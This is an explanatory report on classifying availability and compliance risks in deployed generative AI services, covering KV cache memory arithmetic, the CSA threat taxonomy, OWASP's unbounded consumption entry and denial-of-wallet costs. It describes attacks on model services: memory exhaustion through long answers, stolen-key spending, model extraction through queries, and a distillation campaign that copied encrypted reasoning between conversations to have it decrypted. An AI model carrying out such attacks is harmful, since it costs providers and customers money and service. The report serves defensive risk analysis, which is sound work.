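# How availability and compliance risks to deployed generative AI services are classified and controlled

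## How a generative AI service runs, and how it can become unavailable or non-compliant

A generative AI service is a trained model that a company runs on servers and lets other people use through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training produces the model, and *inference* is running the trained model to answer a request. The *provider* runs the model or the application built on it, and the *customer* uses it under contract. One firm can be both. For example, a shop that buys access to a model from OpenAI and builds a support chatbot on it is OpenAI's customer and its own shoppers' provider.

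A generative AI service can fail in two ways. It can stop answering, or keep answering at a cost the operator can't afford. It can also run normally but break a law, a standard or the company's own rules. Organisations use security frameworks to classify and manage these risks. The frameworks include both problems but define their boundaries differently. Much of the difference depends on which part of the service each framework covers, so this section describes the parts first.

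### One request, from key to bill

When a customer's program sends a question to a model, the provider first checks who is asking, usually with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a reference page for developers, lists the codes the service returns when a request fails. Code 401 means a malformed, revoked or expired key, and 402 means a payment problem. Code 429 means that the account has hit a rate limit or a spending cap, 504 that the request ran out of time, and 529 that the service is overloaded. These failures all look the same to someone waiting at the customer's end, because the application doesn't answer. But the customer can replace a bad key, while only Anthropic can add capacity. If the service sends its answer piece by piece, an error can also occur after the success code has been sent, so a monitor that only counts error codes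 will miss it.

A request that passes these checks goes to a serving engine, the program that runs the model on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, an engine whose inner workings are public, and *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through its code as of August 2025. The server splits the text into *tokens*, the units a language model reads and writes, which are often parts of words. It then adds the request to the queue of the least busy copy of the engine, counting each waiting request as four running ones when it measures how busy a copy is.

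Once the scheduler finds room for a request, the model processes the prompt. The GPU can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all known in advance. This stage ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. The *time to first token* is how long a user waits for the answer to start appearing, including both the time in the queue and the time spent processing the prompt.

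The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. At each step it needs two sets of intermediate results for every earlier token, called "keys" and "values". Recomputing them each time would waste a great deal of computation, so the engine stores them in GPU memory, in the *KV cache*, until it has finished the request. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker, the answer reaches its length limit, or a stop phrase chosen by the customer appears. The engine then frees the memory, and the server returns the answer with a record of usage.

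The provider uses that record to calculate the bill. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens, a lower rate for input cached from earlier requests, and a third rate for output tokens, then adds the three amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a maximum answer length of 128,000 tokens. The output charge is therefore 2.5 cents for a 500-token answer and $6.40 for a maximum-length answer, even if the two questions were equally short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists lower prices, $8 and $40, with the same five-to-one ratio.

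### Why answers cost what they do, and why users share memory

The price of output reflects the work needed to generate it. Kwon and colleagues explain that most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle during generation, because speed is limited by how fast the chip can move data out of its memory. To write one token, it has to read both the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the request's KV cache.

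For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8.2 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 16.4 GB at two bytes per parameter. The L40S, a data-centre card from NVIDIA, has 48 GB of memory and can read 864 GB per second, so reading the weights once takes at least 19 milliseconds. A thousand-token answer needs about a thousand such readings, which take at least 19 seconds, and a ten-thousand-token answer takes more than three minutes.

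Reading all the weights for just one user would be wasteful, so engines process many requests together in a batch, and each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. The simplest method is to start a group of requests together and wait for the longest to finish. *Continuous batching* instead updates the group after every step, replacing any finished request with a waiting one. A short request then doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish, though they still share the card's memory.

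How much memory a request takes is a matter of multiplication. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) gives the formula in its plainest form:

**KV cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number**

The 2 is there because the engine stores both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the model, heads are the parallel units within each layer that relate tokens to one another, and head size is how many numbers each head stores per token. The configuration file that Qwen, the model's development team, publishes for Qwen3-8B lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. So:

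2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

A request of 32,000 tokens, counting both prompt and answer, is close to the model's native limit of 32,768 and fills about 4.7 GB. The model's weights leave 31.6 GB free on the 48 GB card, enough for six such requests. In practice, slightly fewer fit. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran this model on the same card and let the engine use 90% of the memory. That leaves 26.8 GB after the weights, enough for five full requests, though the engine needs some of that space for temporary data. The same 26.8 GB would hold about 360 requests of 500 tokens each.

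So five or six people with long documents can fill a card that would otherwise serve hundreds. Their requests also slow one another down, because with the cache full, each step reads 43 GB instead of 16. A step then takes at least 50 milliseconds instead of 19, and everyone's text appears at well under half the speed. A request for a long answer is worse than a long prompt with a one-line reply, because it holds its memory for thousands of steps.

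When the memory runs out, vLLM either leaves new requests in the queue or evicts a running one and recomputes its cache later. Using memory more efficiently delays this, although the card's total memory stays the same. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier engines, which reserved space for the longest answer a request might produce, used only 20.4% to 38.2% of their cache memory for actual tokens. Their engine allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, and it served two to four times as many requests at the same speed. Chunked prefill, which Gordic also describes, splits a very long prompt over several steps so that it can't take up an entire step.

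The figure of 147,456 bytes per token is for Qwen3-8B, and a model's size doesn't reliably predict how much cache it needs. Vicuna-7B, an older and slightly smaller model, needs 524,288 bytes per token because it has 32 key-value heads, while Qwen3-8B has 8. Qwen3.6-27B is more than three times as large as Qwen3-8B but needs only 65,536 bytes per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. In all of these designs, however, the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and context windows have become very long. For Llama-3-70B, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache for a single sequence of a million tokens at 328 GB, more than four NVIDIA H100 cards can hold.

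### What security covers, and what falls outside it

Security specialists traditionally divide security into three properties. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people can read the data, and a chatbot loses it by showing one user's conversation to another. *Integrity* means nobody can alter the data or the system without authorisation, and a model loses it when an intruder changes its weights. *Availability* means authorised users can reach the service when they need it, and a service that returns only code 529 has lost it.

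A language model service can be available to different degrees. A server may produce thousands of tokens a second while every user waits a minute for the first one. Engineers therefore track what Gordic calls goodput. It counts only the work that meets a promised standard, such as a maximum time to first token, so a service can be down by this measure while all its machines are running.

Cost fits the scheme less well. OpenAI allows customers in its highest usage tier 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra. At list prices, that is $400 a minute if the tokens are all fresh input and $2,000 if they are all output. A program stuck in a loop, or someone with a stolen API key, could spend at that rate without exceeding the limit, and the service would stay up. Security writers call the deliberate version denial of wallet. Frameworks differ on whether it counts as a loss of availability.

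Compliance falls outside confidentiality, integrity and availability. A service can keep its data secret, its model intact and its servers responsive, and still process personal data without a legal basis. Those three properties describe the state of a system, but compliance also depends on the operator and the rules that apply, so it can change suddenly when a rule changes, even if the system stays the same.

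### Attacks, accidents and duties

An *attack* is deliberate, while an *accidental failure* has no adversary behind it. A *breach of a duty* is a failure to do what a law, a contract or an internal policy requires, whatever the cause. The first two terms describe how an event came about and the third describes an unmet obligation, so the same incident can fall under more than one. For example, an attacker might send a service thousands of requests for very long answers, and the service might collapse because an engineer had mistakenly removed the per-user limit a week earlier. The provider might then miss the deadline for reporting the incident to a regulator. This incident includes an attack, an accidental failure and a breach of a duty, and a different person in the company will write up each one.

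The cause can also be hard to tell from the symptoms. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that provoke excessive generation, but its opening example involved no attacker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model, it ran out of capacity because traffic was heavy and the model's reasoning needed more computing than the company had expected. A hostile flood of long requests would have left the servers in much the same state.

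Complying with the law can cause an outage. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, in or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Customers whose products depended on Fable 5 lost the service completely, but keeping it available would have put Anthropic in breach of the order. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and disputed that such a narrow method justified a recall. On 1 July, Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

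A *threat* is something that could cause harm, such as a person who floods the service with expensive requests. A *weakness* is the property of the system that lets the harm happen, in this case the lack of a limit on answer length. A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits the harm, such as a cap on output tokens, an alarm on spending or a contract with a second provider. The distinction matters because a company can rarely remove a threat but can often fix a weakness. It also helps establish who is responsible for what. The provider sets the scheduler's rules and buys the GPUs, while the customer protects its own keys and decides how much each of its users may spend.

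### Four kinds of document

Four kinds of document deal with these risks, and people often cite them as if they were interchangeable.

A *list of threats* names and ranks what can go wrong. Industry associations and volunteer groups, such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), write most of these lists. Nobody has to follow one unless a contract or company policy adopts it.

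A *catalogue of attack techniques* is narrower and more detailed. It records what adversaries do, step by step, so that defenders can describe an intrusion in shared terms. The best known for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. ATLAS has no legal force either, and it covers few accidents because it is designed to describe attacks.

A *catalogue of controls* lists the measures an organisation should have in place. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes one for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. These catalogues are formally voluntary, but companies face some pressure to follow them because auditors check companies against them and large customers ask for the results before signing contracts.

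A *law* binds a company whether or not it agrees. Legislatures write laws, and regulators and courts enforce them with fines or orders that can take a service off the market. Laws usually state a duty, such as keeping a system secure or reporting a serious incident, and leave much of the engineering to the company.

The flood of long requests shows how much the vocabularies can differ. OWASP's "unbounded consumption" describes a weakness in applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled inference. MITRE's "cost harvesting" describes an adversary's action to cause a victim financial harm, so it presupposes intent. The Cloud Security Alliance's "loss of governance/compliance" covers the failure to meet laws, standards or internal policies, and would apply to the missed report. These labels could all apply to the same night. The company still has to find out what happened, who is responsible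 and what to do about it, and a category should be judged by how much it helps someone answer those questions.

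## The Cloud Security Alliance's nine threat categories

In 2024 a working group of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) was preparing its catalogue of controls for AI and needed agreed names for the threats those controls should prevent. Burke, Capotondi and colleagues (2024) supplied them in *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*. The taxonomy was released on 10 June 2024 to give the industry a common language, according to the CSA's download page, *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (2024).

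Most of the document's 30 pages describe the parts of a language model service and the stages of its life, from data collection to retirement. The lists of harms and threats take up less than three pages near the end. Burke and colleagues call both lists "initial", and no definition is longer than three sentences.

### Three impacts and nine threats

The taxonomy sorts harms into impact categories and their causes into threat categories. The three impact categories are loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity and loss of availability, whether caused by accidents or attacks. *Loss of availability* means a disruption that keeps users from the service when they need it. Burke and colleagues give denial-of-service attacks, system failures, unexpected downtime and "excessive billing quotas or computational resources" as examples. They add that the impact categories could expand to include abuse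 or misuse and loss of privacy.

The nine threat categories are more mixed:

| Threat category | What it covers | Does the definition require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Manipulation | Tricking the model into wrong or misleading results, for example with instructions hidden in its input | Yes |
| Data Poisoning | False or biased training data, planted or accidental | No |
| Sensitive Data Disclosure | Unauthorised access to, or leaks of, personal or confidential information | No |
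| Model Theft | Unauthorised access to the model, or copying of it | Yes |
| Model Failure/Malfunctioning | Software bugs, hardware failures, false answers, operational errors | No |
| Insecure Supply Chain | Vulnerabilities in third-party components and services | No |
| Insecure Apps/Plugins | Vulnerabilities in programs that connect to the service | No |
| Denial of Service (DoS) | Attacks that overwhelm the service | Yes |
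| Loss of Governance/Compliance | Failure to meet laws, standards or internal policies | No |

Burke and colleagues define Denial of Service as attacks that aim to disrupt a service's availability or functionality "by overwhelming it with a high volume of requests or malicious traffic". They list downtime, degraded service and loss of trust as the results of such attacks, which can also shut out legitimate users.

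Loss of Governance/Compliance is the risk that a company fails to comply with the "regulatory requirements, industry standards, or internal governance policies" that apply to how it operates and uses the service. The results are legal liability, financial penalties or damage to reputation.

### A few expensive requests

The denial-of-service definition describes a high volume of requests. That suits an ordinary website, where each request uses few resources and an attacker must send a great many. Requests to a language model vary far more in the resources they use. The L40S card in the earlier example holds about 360 requests of 500 tokens but only five of 32,000, so one person with five browser tabs could fill it without sending a high volume of requests.

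The definition could be read in two ways that would cover five long requests. "Malicious traffic" might apply without "high volume", so that five requests would count if someone sent them with bad intent, but then a defender couldn't tell from the definition what to look for. Volume could also be measured in tokens, which makes more sense as engineering because five long requests total 160,000 tokens and 360 short ones total 180,000, so the load on memory is about the same. But the definition measures volume in requests. A company that took it literally would limit requests per minute, and five long requests would pass under any limit loose enough for ordinary users. A cap on the tokens each user can have in progress would stop them.

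Other definitions avoid the problem by describing the effect. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as "the prevention of authorized access to resources or the delaying of time-critical operations". It adds that the critical time may be milliseconds or hours, depending on the service, so a chatbot that takes a minute to start answering could qualify. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a communication standard for industrial machines, lists message flooding, resource exhaustion and application crashes as separate routes to denial of service, so five long requests that exhaust a resource would count even though they don't flood the system. PreventionWeb's *Denial of Service* also separates overwhelming a system with traffic from exploiting its vulnerabilities to exhaust its computing resources.

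The taxonomy's impact category is broader than its threat category. The phrase about "excessive billing quotas or computational resources" is ambiguous. If a customer's heavy use hits a spending quota and the provider cuts the customer off, the customer's users lose access, which is a loss of availability. If the bill keeps growing while the service keeps running, nobody loses access, so the first half of the definition excludes the case even though the example seems to cover it. On either reading, an analyst can record some of the damage from expensive requests but has no good category for the requests themselves.

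An older document had already drawn these distinctions. ENISA's *Cloud Computing*, a 2009 risk assessment from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate entries for resource exhaustion, distributed denial of service (a flood from many machines at once) and economic denial of service. The last of these covers three situations:

- An attacker takes over a customer's account and uses its resources, for gain or to hurt the customer financially.
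- An attacker uses up metered resources through a public channel, for example by flooding a site whose owner pays per request.
- A customer that has set no effective spending limit gets an unexpected load, with no malice involved.

ENISA gives the customer's bankruptcy as the worst case. It also notes that its list of assets omits money; Burke and colleagues' list omits it too. According to Help Net Security's *Cloud computing security benefits, risks and recommendations*, Daniele Catteddu co-edited the ENISA report. Catteddu is also one of the taxonomy's four lead authors, so at least one of them knew the longer list.

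### Outages without an attacker

Under the definition of Model Failure/Malfunctioning, bugs, hardware failures and operational errors can disrupt availability. These events differ from Denial of Service in intent. An outage caused by full GPU memory is a Denial of Service if an attacker filled the memory with long requests, but a Model Failure if a faulty update filled it.

Intent matters for what a company does after an outage, since it would block an attacker's account but roll back a bad update. Intent is less useful in the first hour, when engineers often don't know the cause and would shed load or add capacity either way. A glossary entry from ATIS, a North American telecommunications standards body, includes a definition of *denial of service (DoS)* as the prevention of legitimate access, from accidental or malicious causes. An analyst using that definition could classify the outage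 at once and determine the cause later, but the category would then contain events that need quite different repairs.

A surge of legitimate demand, like the one that left DeepSeek short of capacity after the R1 launch, fits neither of the CSA's categories well. "Operational errors" comes closest, if a bad forecast counts as an error. The *Threats Catalogue* from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has an entry for "Lack of Resources", separate from its entries for the failure and the malfunction of devices.

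Customers can also have trouble classifying an outage at their provider. In *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which Burke and colleagues cite, ENISA lists the failure of a third-party provider as a separate threat. The CSA's supply-chain category covers exploitable vulnerabilities, and its failure category covers faults "within the LLM service". A shop whose chatbot stops because the model supplier is offline could argue for either category.

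The failure category also groups broken hardware with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Spare GPUs help only with the hardware failures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* later lists the same nine categories for its control catalogue but renames this one "Service Failures", which describes a crashed server better than a wrong answer.

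### Whether non-compliance is a threat

There is a good case for removing Loss of Governance/Compliance from the list, because non-compliance is usually a consequence of something else, and any of the other eight categories can lead to it. For example, poisoned training data can produce biased decisions that break discrimination law, and a denial-of-service attack can make a provider miss its contracted uptime. If every such incident also counts as a compliance incident, the compliance total rises with the others but adds no information about causes.

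The BSI's catalogue has the same problem. It lists the violation of laws as a threat, but *T 0.29 Violation of Laws or Regulations* describes it as a possible result of an institution safeguarding its information poorly. One of its examples is a company that sends medical records unprotected over a public network. The threat there is surely interception, and the violation results from the same bad practice.

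A second, weaker objection is that non-compliance is often a lasting state of the organisation rather than an event. A missing policy, for example, can go unnoticed for years. The BSI's *Glossary and definition of terms* defines a basic threat as an event or condition that carries a risk of damage, including damage to financial assets, so a lasting state can qualify. But the glossary also gives a narrower definition for information technology, under which the event or condition must be able to harm the availability, integrity or confidentiality of information. Non-compliance therefore always meets the general definition but only sometimes meets the narrower one, since a missing document may not harm any of the three.

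The taxonomy also has no impact category for fines or legal liability, which Burke and colleagues list as results of non-compliance. Its impact categories cover only loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Only three of the nine definitions require an attacker, so the category can't be removed on the grounds that it does not describe an attack. That test would also remove hardware failures and insecure plugins.

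A control catalogue also needs a category for duties that don't depend on an attack. For example, in their chapter on the service lifecycle, Burke and colleagues tell companies that retire a service to follow data protection rules, such as the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA, when they delete personal data. If a company keeps the data instead, nobody has stolen it, altered it or lost access to it, so the other eight categories don't apply. Without the compliance category, someone sorting controls by threat would have no reason to check for deletion.

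In 2009 ENISA rated compliance problems in the cloud as very likely, with a high impact and a high overall risk. It rated both distributed and economic denial of service as medium risks. These were expert judgements about cloud customers at the time, so the exact ranking shouldn't carry much weight today. ENISA also warned that breaking data protection law could bring administrative, civil and criminal sanctions.

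On balance, the category should stay but be used more narrowly. The objection is valid for breaches that end once engineers fix the technical problem. A missed uptime promise, for example, belongs under whatever caused the outage, with a note about the contract. But the objection doesn't apply to duties that no technical repair can fulfil, such as deleting old data, writing a risk assessment or telling a regulator about an incident. Those need their own controls and usually a different person to run them. A fourth impact category, for legal and financial loss, would also cover the fines.

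Calling the entries "risks", as ENISA did in 2009, would resolve most of the disagreement over the word "threat". In 2020, ENISA instead made "Legal" one of eight threat classes and defined it as legal action by third parties to prohibit something or claim compensation. This definition makes the threat an event that someone causes. It would also cover the US government's order on Fable 5, even though Anthropic complied. But some entries ENISA put in the class don't match the definition. They include a lack of data governance policies, which is a condition rather than an event, and dependence on a single vendor, which ENISA admits may not be a cybersecurity threat.

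The CSA's name for the category also includes "governance", but Burke and colleagues define only non-compliance. The 2009 report listed the two separately. *Loss of governance* meant that a customer gives up control to its cloud provider. For example, the provider's terms might forbid the customer to scan for vulnerabilities, or the provider might subcontract work to companies the customer has never heard of. The compliance entry covered customers who could lose a certification because their provider refused an audit or couldn't show evidence of its own compliance. A shop whose provider changes its terms overnight has lost some control over its own product but may not have broken any rule, so the CSA's definition doesn't cover it.

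### A data leak that breaks privacy law

Suppose a shop stores its support chatbot's transcripts, which include customers' names, addresses and complaints. An outsider guesses an employee's password and downloads the transcripts. The applicable privacy law requires the shop to protect such data and to report a leak to the regulator, and a guessable password doesn't meet the requirement to protect it.

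This is both Sensitive Data Disclosure, because an unauthorised person has obtained personal information, and Loss of Governance/Compliance, because the shop has failed to meet a legal requirement. Burke and colleagues describe each category as "a distinct challenge", but their definition of Sensitive Data Disclosure includes privacy violations as a possible result, and they give no rule for choosing between the two categories. ENISA's 2020 list has the same overlap, with "Disclosure of personal information" appearing under both unintentional damage and legal threats with an identical description.

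Both labels are useful here because they lead to different work. Responding to the disclosure means resetting the password, adding a second login step and finding out what the outsider took. The compliance label adds the task of notifying the regulator, which the shop still has to do after the engineers have fixed the security hole.

Small changes to the facts would change which categories apply. If the outsider had taken only an unreleased price list, with no personal data and no contract protecting it, the case would be a disclosure and probably nothing more. If nobody had broken in but the shop had kept the transcripts a year past the legal deletion date, only the compliance category would apply. If a software bug had shown the transcripts to other customers, Model Failure would become a third category that applied. A company that counts incidents by category has to let one incident count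 in several, or its totals will depend on who filled in the form.

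## OWASP: from model denial of service to unbounded consumption

OWASP publishes a Top 10 list of security risks for applications built on language models. In the first edition, the entry on overuse was about denial of service, much like the Cloud Security Alliance's category. OWASP has since rewritten the entry twice, and it now covers outages, excessive bills and the copying of models.

| Edition | Entry | Main idea | Where model copying belongs |
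|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM04, Model Denial of Service | Heavy requests that degrade the service | A separate entry, LLM10 Model Theft |
| 2025 | LLM10, Unbounded Consumption | Excessive and uncontrolled inference | Inside the entry |
| 2026 | LLM06, Unbounded Consumption | Attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker | Inside the entry |

The codes are only useful with a year attached. "LLM04" meant Model Denial of Service in 2023, Data and Model Poisoning in 2025 and Supply Chain in 2026. Old editions also stay in circulation. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although another page on the site already offered the 2026 one. In October, *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (Simpson, 2026) still named model theft among the risks, although it last had its own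 entry two editions earlier.

### What the 2025 edition added

The 2023 entry described an attacker who uses so much of a model's resources that service gets worse for everyone. It also mentioned high costs as a side effect. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes the 2025 entry as expanding this guidance to include denial of wallet, in which the attacker aims to run up the victim's bill. The 2025 entry also added model theft through queries.

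According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, unbounded consumption occurs when an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", which can lead to denial of service, economic losses, model theft or degraded service. The entry's opening sentence defines inference instead, apparently because of an editing mistake.

This definition describes a weakness in the application, so it requires neither an attacker nor many requests. It covers the five long requests that fill a GPU's memory. It also covers a customer's program that gets stuck in a loop, which the Cloud Security Alliance would have to classify as a model failure.

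OWASP then gives seven examples:

| Example | What happens | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length input flood | Many inputs of different lengths exploit inefficient processing | Outage |
| Denial of wallet | A high volume of operations runs up a pay-per-use bill | Cost |
| Continuous input overflow | Someone keeps sending inputs longer than the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once | Outage |
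| Resource-intensive queries | Unusually demanding queries tie up the system | Outage |
| Model extraction via API | Carefully chosen queries collect enough outputs to copy part of the model | Copying |
| Functional model replication | An attacker trains another model on the first one's answers | Copying |
| Side-channel attacks | An attacker exploits input filtering to learn the model's weights or architecture | Copying |

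Three of the seven examples concern outages, three concern copying and only one is mainly about money. Not all the copying examples require heavy use. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper in OWASP's reference list for the entry, describes how researchers recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, which is too little use for any sensible limit to have stopped them.

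The entry recommends fifteen controls. Six limit the work an application takes on or help it cope with load: input size checks, request rate limits and quotas, dynamic resource allocation, timeouts and throttling, limits on queued actions combined with automatic scaling, and graceful degradation (offering a reduced service instead of none). Logging with anomaly detection is useful against every threat on the list.

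Four more controls mainly address model copying: restricting access to token probabilities, watermarking outputs, training models to detect extraction attempts, and restricting access to stored models. The remaining four are sandboxing, filters for glitch tokens (tokens that make a model malfunction), a central inventory of models, and automated deployment with approval steps.

OWASP's recommendations have two surprising gaps. OWASP names denial of wallet but doesn't recommend a spending limit. It also recommends limiting the size of inputs but not the length of answers, even though output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the OpenAI and Anthropic models priced earlier. Timeouts and resource management would only indirectly shorten the longest answers.

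### Denial of wallet in numbers

Suppose the shop's support chatbot runs on GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Visitors use it for free, and the shop allows each of them ten requests a minute. An ordinary exchange has 500 tokens in each direction and costs:

500 × $0.00001 + 500 × $0.00005 = $0.03

If a visitor finds a way to make the model write its maximum of 128,000 tokens, the same short question costs $6.405. Ten requests a minute is 14,400 a day, so the daily bill for one visitor could be any of these:

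| Length of each answer | Cost per request | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | $0.03 | $432 |
| 12,800 tokens, a tenth of the maximum | $0.645 | $9,288 |
| 128,000 tokens, the maximum | $6.405 | $92,232 |
| Up to 1,000 tokens, because the shop set a cap | $0.055 | $792 |

The visitor stays within the request limit in every row. The $92,232 figure is an upper bound, since models usually stop well before the maximum and reaching that figure would require the shop to have hundreds of answers in progress at once. But even the cost in the second row could ruin a small business within weeks, and the chatbot would keep working throughout. OpenAI wouldn't lose money, because the shop pays for every token.

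The cap on answer length removes more than 99% of the worst case, and a spending cap limits the rest. A daily limit of $20 per visitor stops one abusive visitor without affecting anyone else, but an attacker with a thousand accounts can still spend $20,000 a day. A limit on the shop's total spending guarantees a maximum bill, but an attacker who reaches it stops the chatbot for all visitors, which turns an attack on the shop's money into an outage. The shop probably wants both limits, with an alarm that goes off well before spending reaches the total limit.

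### Cost asymmetry in the 2026 edition

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), written by a vendor of security testing software, describes the latest change as a move from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing and makes the victim spend a lot. In the shop example, the attacker sends a short message for free, and the shop pays $6.40 for the reply.

The asymmetry depends on who pays for the tokens. An attacker with an ordinary pay-per-use OpenAI account would have to pay the $6.40, so the attack would not run up anyone else's bill, though the long answer could still take up memory that other users need. The attack becomes cheap when someone else pays, as with a free chatbot, a flat-rate subscription or a stolen key.

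In newer applications, a single request can also cost much more. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, often without showing them to the user. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a 200-token answer costs one cent. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider bills them as output, which is common, the cost rises to $1.01. jj900314 (2026) adds in *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* that high-resolution images and long conversation histories also add hidden costs, and that the 2026 entry lists the abuse of large contexts as a risk.

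Tool chains multiply the number of model calls. An agent is a model that can use tools and take several steps by itself, and many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Eric reports that OWASP warns of protocols like MCP turning one request into a cascade of further operations. The cost can grow faster than the number of steps, because an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step task uses this many input tokens:

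2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000

That costs $25.50 at the full input price. A 100-step task costs $101, four times as much for twice the steps. Discounts for cached input reduce both figures.

An attacker with stolen credentials uses the victim's account and pays nothing. The attacker's requests also bypass the application, so the shop's limits on its visitors no longer help. Only a limit on the account itself, set with the model's provider, would stop the spending. This use of stolen credentials is known as LLMjacking and has its own entry in MITRE's catalogue.

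According to Invicti, OWASP now considers limits on the number of requests insufficient and asks for token-aware cost controls, spending caps and circuit breakers that halt a runaway agent. These additions cover most of what the 2025 list lacked. OWASP also published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025, and the 2026 entry refers readers to it for models that act on their own.

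However, the new framing suits fraud better than accidents. When a program loops by accident, there is no attacker whose costs could be compared with the victim's. The older phrase "excessive and uncontrolled" describes this case more naturally, and a company should keep using it for its own incidents.

### Ranking by votes and incidents

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth in 2026. In earlier editions, OWASP ranked risks on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents, which counted for one-quarter of the ranking, while the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers to sort the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to be categorised. The other 1,075, about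 14%, didn't count towards any category.

The rankings from practitioner votes and incident data differed most for two other risks. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions) first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident data alone. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data put it near the top, and it finished seventh. Invicti gives only the combined position for Unbounded Consumption and attributes its rise to the new framing around cost.

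The combined position doesn't reveal the two separate ones, and the published weights don't settle the matter. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection would then score at least:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive Information Disclosure is the only entry on which votes and incidents fully agreed. If that means it came second in both, it would score 2 and rank first. But OWASP ranked prompt injection first, so it must have used a finer measure than ranks, such as the number of votes, or left some room for judgement. The move from tenth to sixth is therefore weak evidence that attacks on cost or capacity have become more common, and may just mean that practitioners worry about them more.

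An incident record can show that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory. A large gap between the record and the vote, as with misinformation, is also worth investigating. But a company can't use the counts to estimate how likely an incident is, because nobody knows how many applications ran without one. A small leak also counts as much as a disaster unless someone adds a measure of severity.

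Reporting also complicates the incident counts. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard against a well-known attack and so fewer successes reach the databases. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any well-known risk with few recorded incidents, and the incident data can't confirm it without figures on attempted attacks.

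Denial of wallet is probably underreported compared with crashes. If a single request can crash a widely used serving engine, researchers can report the flaw to a vulnerability database. A shop that receives a $9,000 bill because it didn't set a limit has only its own oversight to report, and some reason to keep quiet about it.

### Model copying doesn't fit well

OWASP puts model copying in the same entry, arguing that attacks on service, money and intellectual property all exploit the same class of vulnerability. A recent campaign against OpenAI is a good test of that argument.

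On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes while it works through a task. OpenAI considered the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where the model turned it into readable text. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

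OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it shut the operation down, there had been 15,000 users. OpenAI said that people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI were behind a core part of the activity, but it published no evidence for this and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected.

At the peak, the average user sent four prompts in two days, too few for any per-user limit to catch without also blocking ordinary customers. If each prompt had produced 10,000 tokens, the two-day total would have been 160 million tokens, which would cost $8,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. A single customer in OpenAI's highest usage tier may use that many in four minutes. The campaign therefore did not threaten OpenAI's capacity or finances. The harm was that a competitor might acquire abilities that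 OpenAI had paid to develop.

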